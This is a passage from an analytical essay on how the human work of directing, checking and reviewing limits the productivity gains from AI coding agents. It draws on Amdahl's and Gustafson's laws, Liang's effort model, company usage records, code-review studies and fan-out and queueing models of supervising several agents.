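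The enlarged problems did not fit in one processor's memory, so the team had to calculate how long one processor would have taken. In their example, a job runs for 10,000 seconds, and the processors spend an average of 40 of those seconds on work that a single processor would not have to do. The machine is therefore 99.6% efficient, which makes its 1,024 processors about 1,020 times as fast as one.

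Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. Scientists who get a bigger machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore held the running time constant instead of the problem, and used a formula that he credited to a colleague, E. Barsis:

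scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

N is the number of processors, and s′ is the share of the parallel machine's running time spent on the serial part. One processor would take as long on the serial part and N times as long on everything else, so the speed-up is s′ + N(1 − s′). With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 0.4%, the speed-up is about 1,020. If s′ stays the same as N grows, the speed-up rises linearly with N, without limit.

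All this depends on the serial part not growing with the problem. At Sandia it hardly grew, because loading a program and reading its input took about as long for a large grid as for a small one. The formula applies to AI work only if human direction doesn't grow with the amount of work. A finer grid needs no extra direction, since the same equations apply at every new point, but a booking system for forty clinics may need more because each clinic may want something different.

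### The share before and after

Newspaper stories about the Sandia result suggested that it had disproved Amdahl's law. Denning replied that both sets of figures follow from the law, under different assumptions about how the problem grows. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) traced much of the confusion to the word "share". Amdahl defines the serial share as a fraction of the time before acceleration, while Gustafson uses the time after it.

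In Shi's example, a program takes 10 seconds on ten processors, and 6 of those seconds are serial, so the serial share after acceleration is 60%. One processor would need 6 seconds for the serial part and 40 for the rest, so the share before acceleration is 6 in 46, or 13%. Gustafson's formula with 60% and Amdahl's with 13% both give a speed-up of 4.6. Putting 60% into Amdahl's formula gives the wrong answer, 1.6. According to Shi, Gustafson made this mistake when he presented his results as an exception to Amdahl's law. His serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8% were shares after acceleration, and the shares before it were about a thousand times smaller.

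The same mistake is possible with human direction. The developer's 4 hours are 10% of the work on the booking page when she builds it by hand, but about 92% with an agent 100 times as fast, because everything else then takes only 22 minutes. The formula 1/h needs the share before acceleration. A firm that used the 92% instead would conclude that AI could never make her more than 9% faster, when it has already made her about nine times as fast.

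Most jobs probably grow somewhat when machines get faster, but not in full proportion. Juurlink and Meenderinck (2012), in *Amdahl's Law for Predicting the Future of Multicores Considered Harmful*, offer a general formula for such cases. In the notation used for the booking page, with g for the factor by which the machine's part of the job grows, it is

speed-up = (h + (1 − h)g) / (h + (1 − h)g/s)

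If g is 1, this is Amdahl's formula. If g equals the machine speed s, it is Gustafson's. Juurlink and Meenderinck take the square root of s as a case in between, since they find constant work too pessimistic and full growth too optimistic. (Nobody will want the resolution of video to rise for ever.) For an agent 100 times as fast as the developer, and 4 hours of direction in every case, the formula gives these results:

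| Coding in the project | Time by hand | Time with the agent | Speed-up | Human share before | Human share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 h | 40 h | 4.4 h | 9.2 | 10% | 92% |
| 360 h | 364 h | 7.6 h | 47.9 | 1.1% | 53% |
| 3,600 h | 3,604 h | 40 h | 90.1 | 0.11% | 10% |

In the largest project, each of her sixteen decisions has to lead to 225 hours of useful work rather than 2.25. If direction instead grows in proportion to the coding, she spends 400 hours directing and the agent spends 36 hours coding. The project would take 4,000 hours by hand, so the speed-up is again 9.2.

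Doing a hundred times as much coding also doesn't necessarily make the result a hundred times better. Denning warned against confusing the amount of work with the size of the problem. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, for instance, a problem twice as large requires four times as many processors.

### Four kinds of effort

Liang argues that human direction grows in proportion to the work, at least wherever the work contains something new. Liang's model treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions. A person spends effort specifying what they want, checking the agent's work, correcting its errors and splitting the task into pieces an agent can handle. The novel fraction, ν, is the share of decisions on which the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants.

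The person has to specify every novel decision, so specification takes effort in proportion to νE. Checking means looking at some fraction of the output, and a larger task has more output. Errors accumulate as the agent goes along, so the person has to put it back on course at regular intervals. Liang gives decomposition a proportional cost too, though without deriving it. Total human effort, H, is then

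H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs of checking, correction and decomposition per decision. If the terms in the bracket are constants, a task twice as large takes twice the effort. A better agent makes the constants smaller, but the effort still doubles. It stops growing only if all four terms are zero, in which case the person states the goal once and goes away. From this Liang concludes that human effort is either proportional to the size of the task or constant, with nothing in between.

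The conclusion depends on five assumptions. The first is that decisions are roughly independent and each takes a fixed amount of instruction. The second is that each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction is constant. The third is that someone has to look at the output to check it. The fourth is that the person knows what they want and only has to communicate it. The fifth is that the agent learns nothing during the task.

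Liang also simulated tasks with 10 to 5,000 decisions. In every configuration, human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the task, with fitted exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. At medium novelty, where 30% of decisions were novel, a person working with an agent needed 0.84 times as much effort as a person working without one. With a more capable agent, this fell to 0.36.

A reader can work out these figures by hand. At medium novelty, specifying 30 decisions in 100 adds 0.30 to the average human effort per decision, and checking adds 0.05. The agent gets 70% of the novel decisions and 5% of the routine ones wrong, which makes 24.5 errors per hundred decisions. Correcting each error takes 2 units of effort, which adds 0.49 and brings the total to 0.84. The exponent was also certain to be near 1, because the program draws every decision independently and with the same odds.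 The simulations illustrate the model's assumptions but don't test whether they hold in the real world. Liang largely concedes this, writing that the linearity "is assumed into the model".

The more capable agent cuts the effort of correction from 0.49 to about 0.04, where 1 is the effort of doing the work without an agent. Specifying what the person wants still takes 0.30, five-sixths of the remaining effort, because Liang keeps the fraction of novel decisions the same. If that fraction also fell to 10%, total effort would drop to about 0.14. The weaker agent looks implausibly bad in one respect, since it fails seven in ten novel decisions even after the person has specified them. When 80% of decisions are novel, using that agent takes 1.99, about twice the effort of working without it, so no sensible person would use it.

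### Can direction grow more slowly than the work?

Liang calls the missing middle the model's sharpest prediction and also "the one most likely to be wrong". It could fail if goals are hierarchical. For example, if the developer decides that all forty clinics will use one template, she settles the same question for forty pages at once. Liang allows that effort might then grow as a power of the task's size, with an exponent somewhat below one, but doesn't say how far below.

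A small difference in the power changes the limit on the speed-up a good deal. For a system that needs 3,600 hours of coding, a hundred times as much as the booking page, direction takes 400 hours if it grows in proportion to the work, and the limit stays at 10. If direction grows as the 0.8 power of the work, it takes about 160 hours and the limit is about 24. If it grows as the square root, it takes 40 hours and the limit is 91.

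The prediction could also fail if the agent learns as it works. Suppose the agent has a one in two chance of needing to ask a question at the second decision, a one in a hundred chance at the hundredth, and so on. Ten thousand decisions would then produce about ten questions. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the framework to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned this way within a single task.

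*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that the human share can shrink as the work grows, at least in one setting. An agent meets one situation after another, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn. Over a long run, the paper's algorithm then avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor would, while asking for help with a smaller and smaller fraction of its decisions.

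Plaut and colleagues prove that without that second condition, any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than its work is, in the worst case, nearly certain to end in catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into sections, where an answer about one section gives no information about the others, and uses more sections for longer runs. This is close to Liang's assumption of independent decisions. So whether direction has to keep pace with the work depends largely on how much the answer to one question reveals about the next.

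The theorem guarantees only that the number of questions grows somewhat more slowly than the number of decisions. Apart from some slower-growing factors, the number of questions grows at most as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If one number is enough, a hundred times as many decisions need up to 46 times as many questions. If it takes ten numbers, they need up to 90 times as many. These are upper limits for one algorithm, and a practical agent might ask far fewer questions. But the theorem alone doesn't show that learning will make human direction negligible.

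Human checking may not have to grow with the work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider how to train a model to write long legal contracts when no expert has time to read them all. Two models argue over whether a contract is correct, narrowing the dispute until a person has to judge only a small part of the contract. Under stated assumptions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is. The models must be able to set out their reasoning in steps that a person with enough patience could check in full.

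Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this requires two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They show how a person could check a single model instead, provided the result would still hold if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. The person then needs to check only a sample, whose size depends on how large that fraction can be, not on the total number of judgements. If the result depends on every judgement, they accept that someone has to check every one.

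A booking system has parts of both kinds. A few badly worded labels on forty clinics' pages do little harm, so checking a sample of labels is enough. But a single page that exposes patients' records ruins the whole system, and a sample could easily miss it. Contracts seem closer to the second case, since a small error can do great harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

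Reducing the human effort needed for checking also doesn't reduce the effort needed for specification. Even with a method that reliably rejects bad booking pages, the developer still has to specify which of many acceptable pages they want. Liang makes the same point, which seems right. If checking, correction and decomposition all took no human effort, the claim that direction grows with the work would rest only on the novel fraction.

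### Preferences that surface during the work

In Liang's test case, an agent gets $10,000 and an instruction to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction fits in a sentence, and the owner can check the result by looking at the accounts. If the owner cares only about earnings, the amount of human direction stays the same however much work the app takes.

Most owners do care about other things, but may not know it until they see a proposal. The agent might suggest an app that may be illegal, one that will collapse after six months, or one for a market the owner can't support. Each time the owner says no, the agent learns of a preference that nobody had specified. Liang thinks the number of such preferences probably grows with the complexity of the work, so even this simple-sounding goal would take human effort in proportion to the work. Similarly, the developer learned from her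 test sessions that patients wanted to cancel appointments.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Liang draws from it. An owner who rejects one app of doubtful legality has probably rejected all of them, and can say so in a sentence. If every preference were that general, the owner would soon run out of new ones, and the amount of direction would level off. Direction would grow in proportion to the work only if the work kept raising questions that earlier answers don't settle. Some will come up only once the app has users, such as whether to advertise to teenagers or whether to drop a feature that a few loyal customers love. The example doesn't show how often such unsettled questions come up.

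The owner could also refuse to hear about any of this and wait for the money. Direction would then be constant, but the app might earn its $100,000 in a way the owner would have forbidden. So the amount of direction depends on both the task and how closely the owner wants the result to match preferences they might discover along the way.

### When the coefficient keeps falling

Even if direction always grows in exact proportion to the work, the limit can rise without end. In Liang's equation, the most one person can get done per unit of effort is one divided by the bracketed term. When that term is 0.36, a person can get done at most 2.8 times as much as without an agent. At 0.14 the limit is about 7 times, and at 0.01 it is 100 times. The exponent is 1 in all three cases, because it describes how small and large tasks compare when the same agent does both. Forecasting next year's limit requires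 comparing this year's agents with next year's on the same task.

An agent with a lower exponent can still need more human effort. Suppose one agent needs units of human effort equal to a twentieth of the number of decisions in a task, and another needs twice the square root of that number. For a task of 400 decisions, the first agent needs 20 units and the second needs 40. The second agent needs less only for tasks of more than 1,600 decisions.

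Liang expects the novel fraction to keep shrinking as agents learn more and firms write their preferences down in tests, style guides and conventions. The paper ends by treating the speed of that decline as more important than the exponent. Liang expects a smooth decline over decades, based on precedents such as writing and calculus, but does not rule out a sudden drop. These precedents are weak evidence about agents that improve every few months.

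Even if the novel fraction falls on each kind of task, the human share of the work as a whole need not fall, because people choose what to do next. Once the agent can produce clinic booking pages while asking almost no questions, the developer may spend her week on a service that no clinic has tried before, where the agent can't guess what she wants. According to Liang, Gustafson's argument holds for routine work, which people can do more of in the same number of hours, but not for exploration. The developer's share of the work falls towards zero if she fills her free hours with more booking pages, but it may hardly fall if she fills them with new ideas.

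## What do records of real AI work show about the human share?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the human share over time, which would require recording how long people spend directing each piece of work and how long the same work would take by hand. Companies and researchers do count how many hours agents run, how many changes people approve and how often people step in. These counts suggest that people now spend less time on each piece of work than they did a year ago, and that more of that time goes to direction.

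### Six agent hours for each employee hour

Some of the fullest records come from Anthropic, whose staff use its agents heavily. Its October 2026 report *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, draws on usage logs, staff records, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, agents worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees personally directed ran for six hours for every hour those employees worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for research departments.

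The count is based on a 40-hour week for each employee, so six to one means 240 agent hours a week. That could be six agents running through the working day, or fewer that also run overnight. The count includes the helpers that agents start for themselves and excludes waits of more than half an hour.

Running time is a poor measure of work. If Anthropic's agents did the same tasks twice as fast, they would run for half as long and the ratio would fall to three to one, even though the employees would get just as much done. The ratio would rise if two agents did the same task by mistake.

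Counts of finished work are more useful. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits (recorded sets of code changes) per engineer rose to about 5.1 times their December level, contracts per legal employee to 3.1 times, and invoices per accounts employee to 1.4 times. If engineers' hours and the size of a commit stayed the same, the time an engineer spends per commit, including direction, fell to about a fifth of its December level. On the same assumptions, time per contract fell to about a third and time per invoice to about 70%. These figures are upper limits on the time spent on direction, because they also include time spent on other work.

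But commits may have changed. According to NDTV, the report itself warns that more code isn't necessarily better. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' output rose sharply. Engineers with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt the agents, so the agents may not explain the whole increase.

However, the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents, which includes writing instructions, building trackers and reviewing results, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This could mean that each project needs more management, but it could equally mean that the other work needs fewer sessions. If the other work needed 60% fewer sessions, the managing share would rise from 10% to 22% with no extra managing. The figure is also a share of sessions, in which an agent may do much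 of the work, rather than a share of people's working time.

The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though the company's tripling in size may alone explain the increase.

### Why 80% waiting is not a human share of 80%

The report's most quoted figure is that agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Using 0.8 as h in Amdahl's formula would give a maximum speed-up of 1.25, so even an infinitely fast agent could finish the work only 25% faster than a person working alone.

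This is the mistake that Shi found in Gustafson's argument, since the 80% is a share after acceleration and h is a share before it. The 80% is also response delay, so it includes time the employee spends at lunch or on other agents. Suppose a session lasts 100 minutes, of which the agent works for 20. The human share then depends on how fast the agent is and how much of the other 80 minutes the employee spends on this session:

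| Speed of the agent compared with a person | Human share if she attends for all 80 minutes | Human share if she attends for 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 44% | 17% |
| 10 times | 29% | 9% |
| 50 times | 7% | 2% |

The same 80% is therefore compatible with a maximum speed-up of about 2 or about 50. The percentage will also tend to rise as agents get faster, even if people spend no more time on direction.

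A person can be busy while their agents wait. If five agents each need 20 minutes of attention in a 100-minute session, they take up all of the employee's time, even though each agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80. One Anthropic engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Business Today interprets the waiting as a sign that human attention has become a major limitation. That seems right, but the percentage doesn't show how severe the limitation is. A better clue is Diario TI's report that in non-technical departments, reading everything the agents produce would take more than half of a working week.

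### A company that doubled its output of code

Review leaves the best records of any part of human direction. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can check before it is merged into the main program.

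He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. To allow for changes that affected the whole company, they subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their estimates come from 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

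The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, or about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved pull requests without comment.

If reviewers spent as many hours reviewing as before, the time per pull request roughly halved. The study didn't measure their hours, so they may have spent longer, but the drop in comments and human reviews makes it likely that each change got less attention. Even so, developers did not undo or fix merged changes more often. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, much of the old reviewing may have found little, or the faults may take longer to appear.

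The company reduced the human share partly by handing over direction to AI. A developer who lets software approve every third change spends less time on approvals but has less say in what goes into the program.

He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what other firms can expect. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools and encouraged experiments. Its staff also knew that managers were counting pull requests, which gave them a reason to produce more. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the size of its effect remains uncertain.

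Open-source projects show the same mixture of more discussion and less review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. AI-generated code can therefore get longer conversations when people review it, but less review overall. For example, if people reviewed all the human-written changes but only half of the AI-generated ones, the AI-generated changes would get 44% fewer rounds on average, despite the longer conversations.

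Approval doesn't seem to delay agents' code for long. GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, projects merged 90% of the agents' pull requests within two weeks, against about 86% of the rest. In February the agents' figure was 83%, lower than for other pull requests. Better code or less careful reading could explain the change.

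### From code to releases

A firm may approve code quickly and still have little to show for it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task away and work on it alone. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before so many developers were using AI. They estimated the combined effect of the tools on each stage of the work:

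| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Diario TI describes a September 2026 revision with more than 500,000 developers, in which commits are up 240% (previously 180%) and projects are up 80% (previously 50%), but releases are still up only 30%.

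Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, which has not sped up as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that follows. In Tadepalli's formula, that value would limit the gain to about 22-fold, instead of about 370-fold, when people keep 10% of the tasks. It is also below Kwa's minimum of 0.5. But the estimate depends on the assumption that human effort is what shrinks the gains from one stage to the next, and several other things could shrink them.

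The steepest drop comes between lines of code and commits, before a colleague would normally review anything. Much of this drop may come from longer code for the same change. At the release stage, a team that releases software once a month can put five times as many changes into each release without releasing more often.

The 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases also cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because these can't release software directly. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents by 20%, which together make about 32%. Without autonomous agents, the increase in commits is 140%. The gap between commits and releases is still large, but smaller than in the headline figures.

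Some of the missing releases may only be late. Quartz (2026) points out that code can ship weeks or months after someone writes it, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. Developers may sensibly leave other apps unreleased because they see no market for them. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

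Some of the delay that people cause may come from work other than giving direction. Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people do because AI is bad at them. A developer who spends a day getting an app to run on old phones is doing work that next year's agents might take over. So the gap between code and releases overstates how much work people would keep if agents could do everything except give direction.

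### How often people step in

Counting how often people intervene measures human direction more directly. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 staff and studied their use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It found that the agent's longest runs without human input had grown from about 10 actions to about 20. In a later study of its own staff, Anthropic found that interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

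The clearest evidence of a decline in the human share is that people stepped in 39% less often in December than in August, while results on difficult work improved. But the intervention rate is an average over all sessions, and the improved results cover only the hardest tasks, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give interventions per successful task. Each remaining intervention may also take longer. If interventions averaged 6 minutes in August and 10 in December, people would have spent about the same amount of attention per session in both months.

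Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people make themselves and which they leave to Claude. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, by about 235,000 people in and outside software jobs. A language model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

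Both percentages are shares of decisions, not of time. Choosing the order of two menu items and choosing to build a cancellation page might each count as one planning decision, though the second could take a week's thought. The figures are also averages for the whole period, so they don't show whether people are giving up planning. Some people already leave most of it to the agent. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with an average of around 10.

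How much work an AI does per prompt also varies with the user's expertise. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's led to five actions and 600 words. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the work. If those actions are useful, experts get more work from each decision, and a firm could reduce its human share by having more knowledgeable people direct the same agents. But the experts may also have more output to read.

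In September 2026, OpenAI said that people had intervened in over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An intervention could mean answering a question in five minutes or spending an afternoon fixing the project, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work people did. Without a figure for the same tasks a year earlier, we also can't tell whether the human share is rising or falling.

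### Attention per accepted piece of work

All these records leave out the minutes of human attention behind each piece of work that someone accepts and keeps using. Without that figure, lower standards can be mistaken for a smaller human share. Suppose a firm cuts the review of each change from 20 minutes to 10, and the proportion of changes that later fail rises from 2% to 8%. If each failure takes three hours of someone's attention to repair, the average change needs 23.6 minutes of attention before the cut and 24.4 after it. The review records would show human direction falling by half, although it had risen slightly once repairs were counted.

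Researchers have begun to estimate how long the work would take by hand. METR (2026) had a language model read transcripts of agents' work and estimate how long an engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates excluded abandoned work and the repair of trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 made by its staff, who also find such times hard to judge. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated engineers' effort from 7,524 merged pull requests to the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

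To find the trend in the human share, researchers would also have to measure how long people spend working and keep the quality of the work constant. They could give successive agents similar tasks, log the time people spend on instructions, reviews and later repairs, and have someone who doesn't know which agent did the work decide whether to accept it. For the clinic's website, they would time the developer's decisions on one booking page this year and a comparable one next year, then add the hours she spends on bookings that go wrong.

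## How many AI agents can one person direct at once?

If an agent works for half an hour after each instruction, the person directing it can spend that time directing other agents. This is called asynchronous work. Fan-out is the number of agents or robots that one person can keep usefully busy this way. Robotics researchers worked out how to calculate it in the early 2000s and tested the calculation on people steering simulated robots and aircraft.

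### From free time to fan-out

Suppose the developer now looks after the websites of forty clinics, and her agents repair faults on them. An agent runs for 30 minutes between decisions, and each decision takes her 5 minutes. Once she has answered one agent, it won't need her again for 30 minutes, which is long enough to answer six others. She can therefore direct seven. In general,

fan-out = running time / direction time + 1

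Olsen and Goodrich derived this formula for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They measure running time as how long a person can neglect a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Each robot takes up a share of the operator's attention equal to the direction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. Each of the developer's agents takes 5 minutes in 35, or a seventh of her attention, so she can direct seven at once.

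A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets its operator neglect it for longer, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might run for a long time on each order, but writing the order could take so long that the operator ends up worse off.

Faster AI agents reduce fan-out, whereas slower robots increase it. For the booking page, each 15-minute decision started 2.25 hours (135 minutes) of coding. If the agents work at the developer's own speed, the formula gives a fan-out of 135/15 + 1, or 10. If they are ten times as fast, they run for only 13.5 minutes between decisions, and her fan-out falls to 1.9. Her maximum output per hour of direction is the same in both cases, but she needs far fewer of the faster agents to reach it. The number of agents someone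 directs is therefore a poor guide to how much they accomplish.

### Races with eighteen robots

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) by having people search a maze for ten hidden targets. Each person had 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and steered each one by dragging a marker to its destination. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of moving robots. Some early volunteers took the payment but didn't try very hard, so the later tests were races between eight people in one room, with cash prizes.

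| Type of robot | Fan-out in a crowded maze | Fan-out in a more open maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles and tries to get closer | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around the obstacles it can see | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People using the same controls kept as few as one or two robots busy or as many as nine, depending on the robot and the maze, so human capacity was not fixed.

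Olsen and Wood also changed the robots' speed. When the bouncing robots went five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. Together they still covered about 80% more ground, calculated by multiplying speed by the number of moving robots.

The formula in this experiment divided the time a robot is active by the time it takes to instruct, without the "+ 1", because the aim was to count only robots that were moving. In the developer's case, the "+ 1" counts the seventh agent, which she deals with while the other six work. The two formulas agree when a machine keeps working during the instruction, as a car does while someone steers it.

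Because nobody could observe how long a participant spent thinking about each robot, Olsen and Wood calculated the direction time from the other two quantities in the formula. They then checked whether it stayed the same when the controls did. It mostly stayed the same, except with the simplest robots when people could hardly keep one going. It rose by 25% to 46% when people had to scroll on a smaller screen. These results are decent but indirect support for the formula.

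An attempt to measure running time by leaving robots alone gave figures that were much too high, because in practice people stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and set short goals when they didn't trust it with long ones. The same must apply to AI agents. If an agent could work alone for two hours but its director checks on it every twenty minutes, its running time is twenty minutes.

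### Requests that nobody notices

The basic formula assumes that the operator attends to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time robots spend waiting:

fan-out = running time / (direction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated aircraft on bombing missions. Three people worked from a table of times and three from a visual timeline. Another three had a timeline with suggested schedule changes. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless they objected within 30 seconds.

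Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits that nobody had noticed averaged 264 seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the formula's estimate of how many aircraft one person could handle fell by 36% for the group with the most automation and by up to 67% for the others. The suggestions seem to have done harm in the busier sessions, where people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed them. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the difference between the two kinds of wait is large.

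Cummings and Mitchell summarise earlier simulations, which found that one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Several studies also found that people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

If each of the developer's agents waited 5 minutes for her, the corrected formula would give a fan-out of 30/10 + 1, or four. But the formula treats both kinds of wait alike. She loses no working time when an agent waits in the queue, because she is busy answering another, but she may be doing nothing while a request goes unnoticed. Waiting time also depends on how many agents she has, which is the number the formula is meant to predict. To find out what happens as she adds agents, she needs a model of the queue.

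### One repairer and several machines

Factories have the same problem when one mechanic looks after several machines. Each machine runs until it breaks down, then stands idle until the mechanic repairs it. In the machine-repair model, the number of machines is fixed, and a machine waiting for repair can't break down again. An agent that can't continue until a person answers its question fits this model well.

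If every run took exactly 30 minutes and every decision exactly 5, the developer could direct seven agents without any of them waiting, making 12 decisions an hour. In practice the times vary, so sometimes three agents stop at once, and at other times all seven are running and she has nothing to do.

Suppose both times follow exponential distributions with those averages, so that many are short and a few are very long. When all seven agents are running, one stops every 30/7 minutes on average. When she is busy, she finishes a decision every 5 minutes on average. Over a long period, the number of agents that need her must rise from zero to one as often as it falls from one to zero, so she must spend 7/6 as much time with one agent needing her as with none.

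With one agent stopped, six are still running, so the next ratio is 6/6. The ratios after that are 5/6, 4/6 and so on. Multiplying them together gives the relative time for each number of agents, and dividing by the total gives the share of her day:

| Agents that need her, including the one she is dealing with | Relative time | Share of her day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 18.5% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 21.6% |
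| 2 | 1.17 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 18.0% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6.0% |
| 6 | 0.11 | 2.0% |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| Total | 5.40 | 100% |

A person directing seven agents has nothing to do for 18.5% of the day. She makes 12 decisions per hour of work, so she averages 9.8 an hour over the whole day, and each agent gets a decision every 43 minutes. The agent runs for 30 of those minutes, waits in the queue for about 8, and waits another 5 while she decides.

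With fourteen agents, the ratios start at 14/6 and the relative times add up to 448. She is then idle for only one part in 448, or 0.2% of the day, and makes 11.97 decisions an hour. Each agent gets one every 70 minutes, so it waits for about 35. The same steps give the figures for other numbers of agents:

| Agents | Share of her time busy | Decisions per hour | Average wait in the queue | Agents running, on average |
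|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.7 | none | 0.9 |
| 4 | 53% | 6.4 | 3 min | 3.2 |
| 7 | 81% | 9.8 | 8 min | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 11.5 | 17 min | 5.7 |
| 14 | 99.8% | 12.0 | 35 min | 6.0 |

Going from seven agents to fourteen lets her make about two more decisions an hour and keeps only one more agent running. The other six mostly make the queue longer. To stay below 70% busy, the level at which operators in the aircraft studies began to struggle, she should direct five agents, which would keep her busy 64% of the time.

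The waits are shorter than the 22 minutes that the simple queue model used earlier for the booking pages would predict for someone who is busy 81% of the time. That model assumed that questions arrive at the same rate however many are waiting. Here each agent stops asking questions while it waits for an answer, so new questions arrive more slowly as the queue grows.

In the model, delays in noticing requests also reduce output. If the developer takes 10 minutes on average to notice that one of her seven agents has stopped, she makes 8.3 decisions an hour instead of 9.8. She is also idle for 31% of the day, often while agents are waiting for her. A reliable alert would raise her output by 18% without adding an agent or making any decision quicker.

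### Where asynchronous work stops helping

If each decision takes 5 minutes, the developer can make at most 12 an hour, however many agents she directs. In general, the limit is 1/d, where d is the time per decision. Asynchronous work brings her closer to that limit only by filling the time she would have spent waiting.

Even this limit assumes that d stays at 5 minutes however many agents she directs. Olsen and Goodrich thought that having to refamiliarize oneself with each robot's situation was probably what mainly limited fan-out. If directing fourteen agents instead of seven raised the average decision time from 5 minutes to 7, she would make at most 8.6 decisions an hour, fewer than with seven agents at 5 minutes each.

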